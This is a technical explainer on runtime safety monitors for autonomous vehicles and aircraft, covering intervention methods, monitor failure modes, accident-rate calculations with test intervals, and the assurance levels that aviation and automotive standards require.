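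Fog shortens the scanner's range. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues reduce the highest safe speed to about a third in haze and a tenth in dense fog. If the air becomes too thick even for these speeds, their monitor sends the main driving software a request to find a safe place to stop.

### When stopping and continuing both have deadlines

When a traffic light turns amber, a vehicle can stay safe by stopping before the line or by clearing the junction before the light turns red. Aniculaesei and Elhajji's monitor compares the distance to the line with the shortest distance in which the vehicle can stop safely and the longest distance from which it can still clear the junction in time. If the vehicle is too close for a normal stop but too far away to clear the junction, it is in the *dilemma zone*, and the monitor triggers emergency braking.

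Suppose the delivery vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second, the amber phase lasts 3 seconds, and the vehicle must travel 15 metres past the line to clear the junction. It can get across in time if it is within 15 metres of the line when the light changes. Gentle braking at 2.5 m/s² takes 23 metres, including the delay, so the dilemma zone lies between 15 and 23 metres from the line. Emergency braking at 5 m/s² takes only 13 metres, so the vehicle can stop before the line from anywhere in the zone.

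If a wet road limits emergency braking to 3 m/s², stopping takes 19.7 metres. A vehicle between 15 and 19.7 metres from the line can then neither stop nor get across in time. The monitor can prevent this only by slowing the vehicle before it reaches that stretch, while the light is still green.

The vehicle committed no traffic-light violations in Aniculaesei and Elhajji's 100 simulated runs. But the runs were set up as approaches to a red light on a straight road, so they are weaker evidence about the dilemma zone.

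### Blocking, switching, altering and shutting down

The simplest form of inhibition is to *block* a command, which works well if the system is safe without that command. For example, a monitor can block the command to open the delivery vehicle's parcel compartment while the vehicle is moving. But blocking a steering command in a bend might leave the wheels pointing in their previous direction, so designers have to know what the system does when no new command arrives.

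The monitor can instead *switch* to a recovery function, as in Simplex. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule in a form that can be written as:

u_act = u_des if the predicted next state is in C_S; otherwise u_act = u_b

Here u_des is the command the controller requests, u_b is the backup command from the recovery function, and u_act is the command that reaches the machine. C_S is the set of safe states, and it must contain only states from which the system can remain safe. It therefore excludes being 2 metres from the van at full speed, even though no collision has happened yet.

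Designers can define this set with an explicit formula, such as the stopping-distance calculation. If they have no formula, the monitor can simulate the recovery function from the predicted state and check that it reaches a small set of states known to be safe. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with an object moving along a line towards a boundary. The small set contains the states in which the object has not crossed the boundary and is no longer moving towards it. The simulation can identify many more safe starting states than the small set contains, but it takes time in every cycle.

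*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes a monitor that stores a sequence of commands that would bring the system back to a safe region, so it doesn't have to work out a recovery after trouble has started. When the controller proposes a new plan that the monitor cannot verify, the monitor carries out the stored sequence and then leaves the backup controller in charge permanently.

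Switching is unsuitable where the recovery function cannot cope with the current state. It can also be abrupt, since full braking replaces whatever the controller was doing. A gentler method is to *alter* the command as little as possible, often with a *control barrier function*. Designers choose a function h(x) of the system's state x that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter allows a command u only if:

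∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The term f(x) is the rate at which the state changes without a command, and g(x) describes how the command alters that rate. The gradient ∇h(x) converts the combined rate into the rate at which the safety margin h changes, which is the left side. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as a positive constant times h. The margin can therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but the maximum allowed rate falls as the margin gets smaller, and the margin cannot shrink at all on the boundary. The filter picks the command closest to the controller's command among those that meet this condition.

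For the delivery vehicle, the state consists of the distance d and the speed v, and the command is the acceleration. Ignoring the delay, designers could use h = d − 0.5 − v²/10, which is the distance left over after allowing for sensor error and braking. If α(h) is simply h per second, the condition at 10 metres per second works out as follows:

| Distance to the van (m) | h (m) | What the filter requires |
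|---|---|---|
| 20.5 | 10 | No acceleration |
| 15.5 | 5 | Braking of at least 2.5 m/s² |
| 10.5 | 0 | Full braking of 5 m/s² |

When the van is 15.5 metres away, the filter leaves the network's command unchanged if the network is already braking at 3 m/s². If the network commands a constant speed, the filter replaces that command with braking at 2.5 m/s².

This method requires an accurate model of how the machine responds. The machine must also always have a command it can carry out that satisfies the condition, which may be hard to ensure when several obstacles are close together. The method does not suit commands that cannot be altered slightly, such as opening a door. For systems with such commands, engineers can build a *shield*, which checks each output against a short list of critical rules and corrects it only when a violation is imminent.

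The last option is to *shut down* the system. This suits a factory robot that holds its position when the power is off, but not a walking robot that would fall over or a vehicle that needs power to steer. An aircraft can shut down its engines as a last resort over empty ground, as the uncrewed cargo aircraft in the F3269 example might, but its designers must then consider where it will land.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

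The kinds of inhibition available to a monitor also determine which rules it can enforce. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider showed that a monitor that watches a program run and can only halt it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations always show up within a finite run.

To stop a run that would break a rule, the monitor must halt it at some point, and it can base that decision only on the actions so far. It will therefore also halt every other run that begins with the same actions, including any that would have gone on to obey the rule. To avoid wrongly stopping those runs, the monitor needs a rule whose every violation becomes certain after a finite number of actions. Such rules are called safety properties. For example, a monitor can enforce the rule that a vehicle stays out of a tram lane, but not the rule that it eventually arrives.

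A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's theory by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passage of time. The rule that the delivery vehicle must slow down within 1 second is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it by halting the software, because time keeps passing and halting the software does not slow the vehicle.

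Later researchers studied monitors that can *edit* a run by suppressing or inserting actions. Suppose a delivery robot may open a parcel locker only if it eventually records the delivery. Opening the locker first does not break the rule, because the record might still follow. A monitor that can only halt the robot therefore cannot enforce the rule. An editing monitor can hold back the command to open the locker until the robot issues the command to record the delivery, then let both through. If the robot never issues that second command, the locker stays closed and the rule still holds.

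Unlike a parcel locker, a car approaching an obstacle cannot wait. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, therefore combine delays with other edits that take effect at once. They write each rule as a *hybrid automaton*, a model that has separate modes, such as accelerating and cruising, and equations for how speed and distance change in each mode. Conditions in the model determine when the system may enter a mode and how long it may stay there.

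Their example is a car with a faulty cruise control that must stay more than 10 metres behind the car in front. It starts 95 metres behind at 10 metres per second, while the front car drives at a constant 50 km/h. The cruise control issues one command per second, and without the monitor the gap eventually falls below 10 metres. The monitor makes four changes:

| Time (s) | Command from the cruise control | Monitor's response |
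|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Accelerate | Delays the command until 1.29 seconds, when the gap has grown to 100 metres |
| 5.22 | None | Inserts "cruise" because the gap has fallen below 100 metres |
| 9.0 | Accelerate | Suppresses the command because the gap is only 79 metres |
| 10.67 | None | Inserts "decelerate" because the gap has fallen to 70 metres |

The monitor inserts two of these commands between the one-second steps. At 5.22 seconds, the car was accelerating at 3 m/s², so if the monitor had waited for the next step, the car would have sped up by another 2.3 metres per second.

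Sarwar and colleagues also state that a rule is enforceable only if every permitted state has at least one available action that leads to another permitted state. This condition generalizes the stopping-distance problem. If the model permits a state in which the brakes can no longer prevent a collision, no monitor can enforce the rule from there. Designers have to remove such states from the permitted set, which makes the monitor act earlier.

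The evidence for the method is still limited to one simulated run in which the front car never brakes. The average response time was 4.67 milliseconds, but a safety calculation must use the longest response time. Sarwar and colleagues leave noisy sensors and tests on physical hardware to future work.

### Matching monitors and recovery functions

The coverage rule in ASTM F3269 requires designers to exclude any conditions that lack a capable monitor or a workable recovery function. Nagarajan and colleagues described the second edition while ASTM was still voting on it. They explain that designers choose the relevant dimensions, such as speed or sensor range, and apply the rule to each combination of conditions, called an *operating point*.

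Suppose the delivery vehicle's sensor can reliably detect obstacles up to 20 metres away. The following table applies the rule to a few operating points.

| Operating point | Capable monitor? | Workable recovery? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry street, 10 m/s | Yes, it needs 13.5 metres | Yes, braking | Allowed |
| Wet street, 10 m/s | No, it needs 23.5 metres | Yes, braking | Excluded |
| Wet street, 9 m/s | Yes, it needs 19.4 metres | Yes, braking | Allowed |
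| Level crossing, 5 m/s | Yes | No, the vehicle may stop on the tracks | Excluded until it has another recovery function |

The wet street example shows why designers cannot assess the sensor and the brakes separately. Both work, but the sensor detects the van too late for the brakes to stop the vehicle in time. The designers could fit a better sensor or better tyres, or limit the speed to 9 metres per second when it rains. To enforce this limit, the vehicle must have a reliable way to detect rain.

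The recovery function may perform worse than the controller. For instance, it might drive slowly or abandon the delivery, but it has to work safely wherever the controller may operate. The method also depends on the designers choosing the right dimensions. If they consider speed and rain but forget hills, every point in their table can look covered even though a steep street has no adequate recovery.

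### When monitors disagree

A vehicle with several monitors can receive conflicting instructions. On a level crossing, the obstacle monitor might tell the vehicle to brake for a cardboard box while a second monitor tells it to leave the tracks. Checking the rules for conflicts during design can reveal such a case, but the vehicle still needs a rule for what to do when it happens.

F3269 allows a safety monitor to contain several smaller monitors, each of which may recommend its own recovery function. The smaller monitors might vote on whether to intervene, or each might cover a different situation. Either way, the safety monitor must send the switch exactly one selection. Nagarajan and colleagues say that designers must define clear priorities, but the standard does not prescribe how. They also advise considering whether each recovery function is available and working, since a high-priority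 recovery is useless if its actuator has failed.

A fixed order of priority is easy to verify, but if obstacles always come first, the vehicle will stop on the tracks for the cardboard box. Nagarajan and colleagues mention an initial 2020 proposal to set priorities by risk. The vehicle could then drive over the box when a train is coming, but the monitor would have to estimate how dangerous the box and the train are, which brings back some of the complexity that designers hoped to leave in the controller. Nagarajan and colleagues list arbitration between monitors as a problem that needs more research.

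Switching between recovery controllers can also be useful. Jäger and colleagues gave their pavement robot an ordered list of them. During a recovery, the monitor may switch to a faster controller once the robot is in a state from which that controller can safely take over. The monitor works through the finite list in order, so it can switch only a limited number of times in each recovery.

### When control may return to the controller

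After the monitor intervenes, the system may become safe enough for the controller to resume. If the monitor uses the same threshold for taking control and giving it back, control can switch rapidly back and forth between the monitor and the controller, which engineers call *chattering*.

This can happen to the delivery vehicle when its brakes work better than assumed in the calculation. Suppose the monitor triggers at 13.5 metres, and the brakes respond after 0.2 seconds and slow the vehicle at 7 m/s². When the vehicle has slowed to 7 m/s, it is 7.9 metres from the van. The trigger distance at that speed is 7.5 metres, so the monitor gives control back to the network. The network still hasn't detected the van, so it accelerates the vehicle, and the monitor soon has to brake again.

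Tiny errors can have the same effect. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) explains that the computer's rounding errors can push the state back and forth across the switching boundary. A fluctuating disturbance can also do this, as fast as the disturbance changes. The paper adjusts the commands so that the system slows down as it approaches the boundary, so only a larger error can push it across.

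Another solution is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) requires the risk to remain acceptable for a set number of seconds before a learned controller takes over again. The wait also gives that controller a better starting state. The paper shows that its mathematical guarantee still holds with this added condition, because the recovery function covers the states that the learned controller gives up.

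*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) looks at the safety margin instead. It returns control only when another intervention is unlikely for the next m time steps. One part of its condition is:

h ≥ m × η × |rate of change of h|

If the safety margin h is changing by 4 metres per second, and the designers want ten time steps of length η = 0.05 seconds without an intervention, h must be at least 2 metres. This is an estimate, because the rate of change may increase after control returns. Using the largest possible rate would give a guarantee, but it could leave the backup controller in charge for longer than the designers want. They can accept the estimate because the monitor keeps running and can take control again if necessary.

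Jäger and colleagues' monitor returns control when the robot's state enters a region where, according to their mathematical model, the robot remains stable however often control switches. Because there is no fixed waiting time, a robot that recovers quickly can resume its work quickly. The stability guarantee again depends on how well the model matches the robot.

In these methods, the decision depends on the state of the machine, not on whether the controller has corrected its mistake. Bansal and colleagues instead base it on what the controller has detected. Their monitor brakes when the main driving software has missed an obstacle that poses a collision risk, and releases the brakes once the software has detected it. If a deer jumps into the road, the monitor gives control back as soon as the software detects the deer, even if the car then hits it. They argue that hitting the deer might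 be better than swerving into another car, and that the monitor cannot tell which is better because it cannot plan a path.

But the driving software might also detect the deer and plan a bad response, and the monitor would not intervene. This would be unacceptable in a strict doer/checker design, where the checker alone is responsible for safety. Bansal and colleagues' monitor protects against failures to detect obstacles. Its designers would have to add verified path planning to protect against bad decisions about detected obstacles too.

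## How can a monitor fail, and why does its loss count as a failure?

A trigger distance of 13.5 metres protects the delivery vehicle only while the monitor runs on time, receives correct distances and can operate the brakes. If one of these conditions fails, the vehicle may drive exactly as before, because the neural network still controls it. The failure affects the vehicle's behaviour only when the monitor next has to apply the brakes.

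*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on assessing aircraft systems, defines a failure as an event after which a part no longer works as intended, including both loss of function and malfunction. For example, a monitor loses a function if it misses a van and malfunctions if it brakes for a plastic bag.

A *total loss of monitoring* means the monitor can no longer detect or act on any violation. In a *partial loss of monitoring*, the monitor still runs but misses some of the limits, situations or deadlines it should cover. Either loss can be announced, or it can be a *silent failure*, which nothing detects or announces when it occurs. Aviation rules call this a latent failure. False interventions can also be silent if nobody recognizes them as false.

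| Failure | Announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | The monitor's computer shuts down and the vehicle alerts its operator | The monitor's program freezes while its output still reads "no danger" |
| Partial loss | The monitor reports that its left-hand sensor has failed | Dirt covers the left-hand sensor, which then reports an empty street |
| False intervention | The vehicle brakes, and the operator sees from the record that the road was clear | The monitor keeps reducing the network's speed commands without need, which looks like cautious driving |

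Not all engineers use "silent" in this sense. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004) uses "silent failure" for a component that stops sending anything. Such a failure can be easy to notice. If the vehicle's switch expects a message from the monitor every 50 milliseconds, it can detect a missing one. A frozen monitor that keeps sending "no danger" is much harder to notice, because a healthy monitor sends the same message on an empty road.

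### How a running monitor can miss a demand

A monitor can lose part of its function in many ways. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, lists incomplete coverage, stale information, incorrect thresholds, interrupted service and too many alerts as monitor failures. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) used workshops for a UK defence laboratory to identify what could undermine a safety case that relies on a monitor. They found similar problems, including monitors that sometimes take too long to complete their checks.

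A short delay is enough to cause a collision. The delivery vehicle's trigger distance allows 3 metres for the delay, 10 for braking and 0.5 for sensor error. Suppose the sensor overstates the distance by half a metre, which uses up the margin, and the monitor takes 0.1 seconds longer than its designers assumed. At 10 metres per second, the vehicle travels one more metre before it starts to brake. It then has 9 metres in which to stop and needs 10, so it hits the van at:

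√(10² − 2 × 5 × 9) = √10 ≈ 3.2 metres per second

This is about 11 km/h, nearly a third of the original speed. The missing metre matters so much because a braking vehicle loses more speed in its last metre than in any earlier one.

Other faults can also make the monitor trigger a metre too late. Its readings might be 0.1 seconds old when they arrive, or somebody might have set the threshold to 12.5 metres. If the distance reading freezes at 20 metres, the monitor never triggers, even though it applies its rule correctly to every reading it receives.

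The average delay can be misleading too. If the monitor checks every object in view, it may be slowest in a crowded street, which is also where the network is most likely to make a dangerous mistake. A monitor that is late in 1 per cent of its cycles could therefore miss far more than 1 per cent of demands.

Sometimes the monitor detects the danger and commands braking, but a broken cable keeps the command from reaching the brakes. If the monitor can intervene only through the brakes, this is a total loss, even though a check of its software would find nothing wrong. If the monitor can also cut power to the motor, the loss is partial, because the vehicle would still slow down, though perhaps not soon enough.

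A monitor can lose coverage without any change to its own parts. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a monitor can go out of date as sensors degrade or the environment changes. For example, worn brakes might slow the delivery vehicle by only 4.5 m/s² instead of 5. Braking would then take 11.1 metres, and a threshold that was correct when the vehicle was new would be more than a metre too short.

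### When the monitor intervenes without need

Safety engineers in the chemical industry divide failures into safe and dangerous ones. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes safe failures as those that could lead to an unnecessary shutdown, or spurious trip. Dangerous failures may prevent the protection from working when it is needed.

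These labels do not transfer well to autonomous machines. A chemical process may be safe once a valve has closed, but a vehicle that stops suddenly can endanger a cyclist behind it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that a sudden stop can be hazardous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load.

Suppose, for illustration, that the delivery vehicle brakes unnecessarily once in 1,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of these stops injures somebody. This adds one accident per million hours. A safety case based only on missed demands would omit these accidents.

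False interventions can also lead to missed demands. An operator who receives fifty false alerts a day may overlook a genuine one, or switch the monitor off to get the parcels delivered. Bloomfield and colleagues add that an attacker might provoke interventions deliberately. Some monitors check how confident the perception software is in its output, so misleading images could push that confidence outside the permitted range and force the system into a restricted mode.

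### Why a silent loss matters before anything happens

Suppose the delivery vehicle's network creates one demand per 1,000 hours of driving. Without a monitor, each demand would cause an accident, so there would be 1,000 accidents per million hours. In their safety case, the developers accept that the network will make these mistakes but argue that the monitor will prevent almost all of the resulting accidents. This reduction in risk is the monitor's *safety credit*.

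Now suppose the monitor fails silently on a Monday morning. The vehicle continues to deliver parcels and stop at traffic lights. It drives just as it did before, because a working monitor would not have intervened on these trips either. On Thursday, low sun blinds the camera and the network steers the vehicle towards a parked van. A working monitor would have braked for a few seconds, but without one the vehicle hits the van.

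The safety case had allowed for the network's mistake, but the monitor's absence was unexpected, and it had begun on Monday. From then on, the vehicle's risk was roughly that of a vehicle without a monitor, so the loss counts as a failure from the moment it occurs, whether or not the monitor is later needed. The FAA similarly treats the loss of a warning as a failure condition in itself, because it affects the crew's ability to cope with the problem that the warning should announce.

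The same reasoning applies to the F-16 whose pilot lost consciousness over Arizona. If its ground-collision system had silently failed, the aircraft would have flown the same until the first flight that needed the system, and the pilot would have died on that flight.

### Which failure comes first

The monitor's loss and the network's mistake cause a collision only if the monitor breaks first. If the network misses the van while the monitor still works, the vehicle brakes and stops. If the monitor then breaks five minutes later, the van is no longer a danger. But if the monitor is already broken when the network misses the van, nothing stops the vehicle.

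PTC's *Figure D10*, part of a manual for risk-analysis software, explains how to model this order. In its example, from the aircraft safety assessment guide ARP4761, two parts must fail before the aircraft produces an erroneous output. One part can fail silently, as a monitor can, and the other is known to be working at the start of each flight. The erroneous output occurs only if the silent failure comes first, so the software counts only one of the two orders.

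The opposite order is harmless only if the intervention ends the danger. If the vehicle stops for the van and then hands control back to a network that is still blinded by the sun, the vehicle depends on the monitor continuously. If the monitor fails then, a collision could follow within seconds.

A silent failure also adds risk for longer than an obvious one. MathPages' *Failure Rates and Normalized Probabilities*, a technical note on aviation risk calculations, distinguishes between the flight on which a failure arises and all the flights on which it is present. A failure that the crew notices at once and engineers repair before the next flight is present on only one flight, but a failure that nobody notices for a month endangers every flight in that month.

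Engineers call the period at risk the *exposure time*. The FAA measures it from when a part was last known to be working properly until it will next be known to be. If the delivery vehicle's monitor passes a test on 1 March and fails the next one on 1 April, any trip in March could have been unprotected.

### Calculating the accident rate

Exposure time can matter as much as the monitor's failure rate. Suppose the monitor fails completely and silently once per 100,000 hours on average (10⁻⁵ per hour), and engineers test it every 1,000 hours.

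The chance that it fails between two tests is about 1 per cent. The failure is equally likely to happen early or late in the interval, so on average it lasts 500 hours before the next test reveals it. The monitor is therefore out of action for an average of 5 hours in every 1,000. This fraction is its *average unavailability*:

average unavailability = failure rate × test interval / 2 = 10⁻⁵ × 1,000 / 2 = 5 × 10⁻³

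HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses this formula for industrial safety equipment and calls the result the average probability of failure on demand. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* explains that the same number can also be the average fraction of a test interval during which the protection is not working.

With one demand per 1,000 hours, the accident rate is:

accident rate = demand rate × average unavailability = 10⁻³ × 5 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

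This is 5 accidents per million hours. If engineers tested the monitor every 10 hours, a failure would last only 5 hours on average, and the accident rate would fall to 0.05 per million hours. The monitor would break just as often, but there would be a hundred times fewer accidents. A fleet that drives two million hours a year would have one accident every ten years instead of ten a year.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

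- The monitor's failure rate and the demand rate stay constant.
- Each test finds every failure, and engineers repair it immediately.
- A working monitor averts every demand, and every other demand causes an accident.
- The monitor's failures and the demands occur independently.

The last assumption is doubtful if one cause, such as low sun, can blind both the network's camera and the monitor's sensor. The monitor would then be needed most often when it was least able to respond, and the true accident rate could be much higher.

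The formula also holds only when demands are rare compared with tests. HSE's rule of thumb is that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be much less than 1. With a test every 10 hours the product is 0.01, but with a test every 1,000 hours it is 1, so the figure of 5 accidents per million hours is too high. That figure counts every demand that occurs while the monitor is down, although the first accident would reveal the failure. Counting only the first accident gives about 3.7 per million hours.

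Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) found the same tendency in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, which simulated a safety system with two redundant channels. As demands became about as frequent as tests, the standard formula increasingly overestimated the rate of hazardous events. In their model, either a test or a demand could reveal a hidden failure. A demand may expose a fault in one channel while the other still prevents the accident, but the operator learns of the fault only by checking both channels afterwards.

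A vehicle with a single monitor does not have this advantage. If nobody tested the monitor, each failure would stay hidden until the next demand, when it would lead to an accident. The result would be about 10 accidents per million hours, one for each monitor failure. HSE describes the purpose of testing as finding dangerous failures before a real demand reveals them.

An announced loss adds to the accident rate only if the vehicle keeps operating without the monitor. Lundteigen and Rausand make the same point about repairs, where known downtime matters only while the protected equipment is still running. Suppose announced losses are as frequent as silent ones, and the operator lets the vehicle drive for another eight hours after each one. This would add 0.08 accidents per million hours, which is more than silent losses add when engineers test the monitor every 10 hours.

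### How a partial loss can outweigh a total one

Suppose a mechanic fits a bracket that blocks the monitor's view to the left, and 10 per cent of demands come from that side. The regular test places an obstacle straight ahead of the vehicle, so the monitor passes every time and the blind spot is permanent. One demand in ten now leads to an accident.

| Situation | Share of demands not averted | Accidents per million hours |
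|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 1,000 |
| Full coverage, test every 1,000 hours | 0.5% | 5 |
| Full coverage, test every 10 hours | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 10% of demands unwatched, test every 10 hours | 10% | 100 |

The unwatched demands cause 100 accidents per million hours (10⁻⁴ per hour). This is 20 times the rate from total losses of the monitor when engineers test it every 1,000 hours, and 2,000 times the rate when they test it every 10 hours. Testing more often does not reduce accidents from unwatched demands, because the test never checks the left side.

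The monitor is still valuable because it prevents nine accidents in ten, but a safety case that claimed 0.05 accidents per million hours would be badly wrong. With a test every 10 hours, the unwatched demands would cause no more accidents than total losses of the monitor only if they made up at most one demand in 20,000.

A temporary partial loss can matter as much as a total one if it happens more often. For instance, mud might block the left-hand sensor once per 10,000 hours and stay there until the 1,000-hour test. The blockage affects only a tenth of the demands but happens ten times as often as a total loss, so it causes about the same number of accidents.

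HSE illustrates the effect of incomplete tests with a valve that must close in an emergency. The example uses invented failure rates. The valve fails 0.016 times a year, and the plant can test it fully only once every four years, so its average probability of failing on demand is 3.2 per cent. A quarterly test that moves the valve partway reduces this to 1.5 per cent, because it detects faults such as a stuck valve.

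Even an hourly partial test would leave the probability at 1.4 per cent. The test cannot show whether the valve closes completely, and it misses some other faults. The faults it misses can stay hidden for up to four years, and they soon account for almost all of the risk.

Developers can learn little about the protection a monitor provides from its breakdown rate alone. They also need to know which demands it misses while it is running, and which of those misses their tests would find.

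### Does a monitor outside the control loop do harm when it stops?

Some monitors sit outside the normal path from the controller to the wheels. They read the commands and send one of their own only when intervention is needed. When such a monitor stops, it can no longer intervene, but the network's commands still get through. The loss may therefore seem harmless, since the vehicle is no worse off than one that never had a monitor.

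But without a monitor, the vehicle would have 1,000 accidents per million hours, and its developers could not have made a credible safety case for putting it on public streets. They put it there because they expected the monitor to prevent most of those accidents, so when the monitor fails, we should compare the vehicle with the one they promised, which had a working monitor.

The objection is sound if nobody takes safety credit for the monitor. Developers can check this by repeating the risk calculation assuming the monitor never works. Suppose the target is at most one accident per million hours. With a demand every 1,000 hours, the vehicle misses the target by a factor of a thousand, so it depends on the monitor. If a better network created only one demand per two million hours, the vehicle would meet the target without the monitor.

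The FAA uses a similar test for hidden failures in aircraft. Manufacturers normally have to eliminate such failures where practical or limit how long they last. This requirement does not apply if the aircraft would meet its safety objectives even with the hidden failure present.

People can also come to rely on a monitor that the original safety case did not depend on. After a year without collisions, a fleet operator might raise the speed limit or withdraw the attendants who walked beside the vehicles. If the monitor is the reason this seems safe, the operator now relies on it, and its loss matters even if nobody has updated the safety case.

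A monitor that can apply the brakes can cause harm by braking when it should not, even if the safety case does not rely on it and wherever it sits in the control system. Similarly, passenger entertainment systems on aircraft have no safety function, and the FAA does not require manufacturers to show that the films play properly. But it does require them to show that the equipment will not disturb other systems or endanger people, for example by starting a fire.

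A device that only records data for the developers could meet this standard, provided nobody relies on its records to keep the vehicle safe. The delivery vehicle's monitor could not, because it has to prevent 999 of every 1,000 accidents to meet the target of one accident per million hours, and it can apply the brakes in traffic.

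## What do standards and regulations require of the monitor?

Most safety standards require developers to build and check a function more carefully the more harm its failure could cause. A function's *assurance level* states how much rigour the standard requires. Developers assign a monitor's level as they would any other function's, by asking what could happen if it failed.

For large passenger aircraft, the FAA sorts failures into classes by their worst effect and sets a maximum frequency for each. The last column shows the assurance levels that aircraft developers usually assign.

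| Class | Worst effect | Most it may happen, per flight hour | Usual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A |

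The frequencies apply to breakdowns whose rate engineers can estimate, such as a cracked connector. They are little help with a programming mistake, which causes a failure every time the triggering situation occurs. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA therefore expects a disciplined development process, which must be more rigorous when the possible failure is more severe. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, lists 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D.

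The FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021) explains that a rocket launch operator must identify every computing item that affects safety and set requirements for each according to how critical it is.

### Inheriting the controller's level

Suppose a neural network flies an aircraft with several people on board, and a mistake could crash it. Without a monitor, the network would need level A, which its developers cannot achieve. They add a monitor that takes control from the network when it makes a dangerous mistake. A crash now requires the monitor to fail too, so the monitor's failure allows the same harm that the network's mistake would have caused without the monitor.

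As Nagarajan and colleagues describe ASTM F3269, developers first determine the assurance level that the controller's function requires, and every component that bounds the controller must then have that level. If the function requires function development assurance level A (FDAL A), the input manager, safety monitor, switch and recovery function all need FDAL A. Developers who put a monitor around an unproven controller therefore still have to do the level A work, but on simpler components.

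ASTM's published edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), says more generally in its scope that the components must meet the level "dictated by a safety assessment process". The two versions should usually require the same level, but the published wording might allow a lower one if the assessment finds that another protection, such as a parachute, would prevent the harm even when the monitor fails.

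ISO 26262, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety in road vehicles, contains a similar idea. Its levels, called ASILs, run from A to D, with D the strictest (in aviation, A is the strictest). Developers may split an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts. One permitted split, which fits the doer/checker design, keeps the monitor at ASIL D and requires only ordinary quality management for the controller. Another split assigns ASIL B to both parts, which lowers the demands on the monitor but means that the controller, a neural network, must meet ASIL B.

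### Listing the ways a monitor can fail

Before developers can assign a level, they need to know how each function could fail. Aviation engineers find out with a *functional hazard assessment*. Wasson, Neogi and colleagues (2022) demonstrate the method on an imagined electric air taxi in *Functional Hazard Assessment for the eVTOL Aircraft Supporting Urban Air Mobility (UAM)*. They list the aircraft's functions and describe the dangerous state that would result if each one were absent, late or wrong, along with its possible consequences and their severity. If the risk is too high, they propose a design change, which becomes a new safety requirement.

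Analysts can leave a monitor out of this analysis from the start if they don't list monitoring as a function. Wasson and colleagues chose four main functions (flying, navigating, communicating and transporting) and placed monitoring tasks under the first two. They mention an earlier assessment of uncrewed aircraft that listed "Mitigate" as a main function, because the aircraft would have to do much of the monitoring that a pilot normally does. The analysts therefore had to look for hazards in that function too. Wasson and colleagues found no single correct way to divide an aircraft's functions. Their team of six consulted more than twenty documents over several meetings before settling on four.

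A complicated monitor can have a short list of possible failures. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind that can force a low-flying aircraft down. The system's software may be complex, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict windshear.

For light aircraft, the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) suggests how to classify such failures. Its table has separate columns for total loss of a function, loss of the main means of providing it while a backup still works, and malfunction without warning. One entry is the stick pusher, a simple runtime monitor that intervenes when the aircraft is about to stall by pushing the control column forward to lower the nose.

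| Failure of the stick pusher | Suggested class |
|---|---|
| It stops working and nobody is told | Hazardous |
| It stops working and nobody is told, but the separate stall warning still works | Major |
| It stops working, the pilot is told and the stall warning still works | Minor |
| It malfunctions, for example by pushing when it should not | Catastrophic to hazardous, depending partly on whether the pilot can override it |

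Telling the pilot about the loss lowers its class from major to minor, because the pilot can then stay well away from a stall. Pushing at the wrong moment can be worse than not pushing, since it can send an aircraft that is flying normally towards the ground. The FAA offers these classes only as a guide, and the right class depends on the aircraft.

The table has no separate column for a monitor that still runs but misses some dangers. This failure would probably belong under malfunction without warning, because the pilot would go on trusting the monitor. The column for losing the main means covers a milder case, in which a backup still does the whole job.

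Military guidance also distinguishes losses of function that occur without warning from those that occur with one. An example in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* lists "unannunciated loss of deceleration capability" as a failure condition in which the aircraft runs off the end of the runway at high speed.

### Loss of monitoring as a failure in itself

In its guidance on systems that detect failures and warn the crew, the FAA states that "the loss of annunciation" (failure to warn the crew) "should be considered a failure condition in and of itself". The FAA classifies this loss as major unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. If the undetected failure of another system would be catastrophic, that failure and the loss of its warning must also not occur together more than about once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers must assess false alerts too.

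This guidance describes one acceptable way to meet the law and is not binding. The binding rule, section 25.1309(c) of the US aviation regulations, requires the aircraft to inform the crew of unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act. The FAA explains that this can apply even when a failure has no noticeable effect on the flight, because the crew may still need to know that the safety margin has shrunk, for instance so that they can land early, before a second failure makes the situation dangerous. A driverless vehicle has no crew, so it would have to alert a remote operator or respond automatically.

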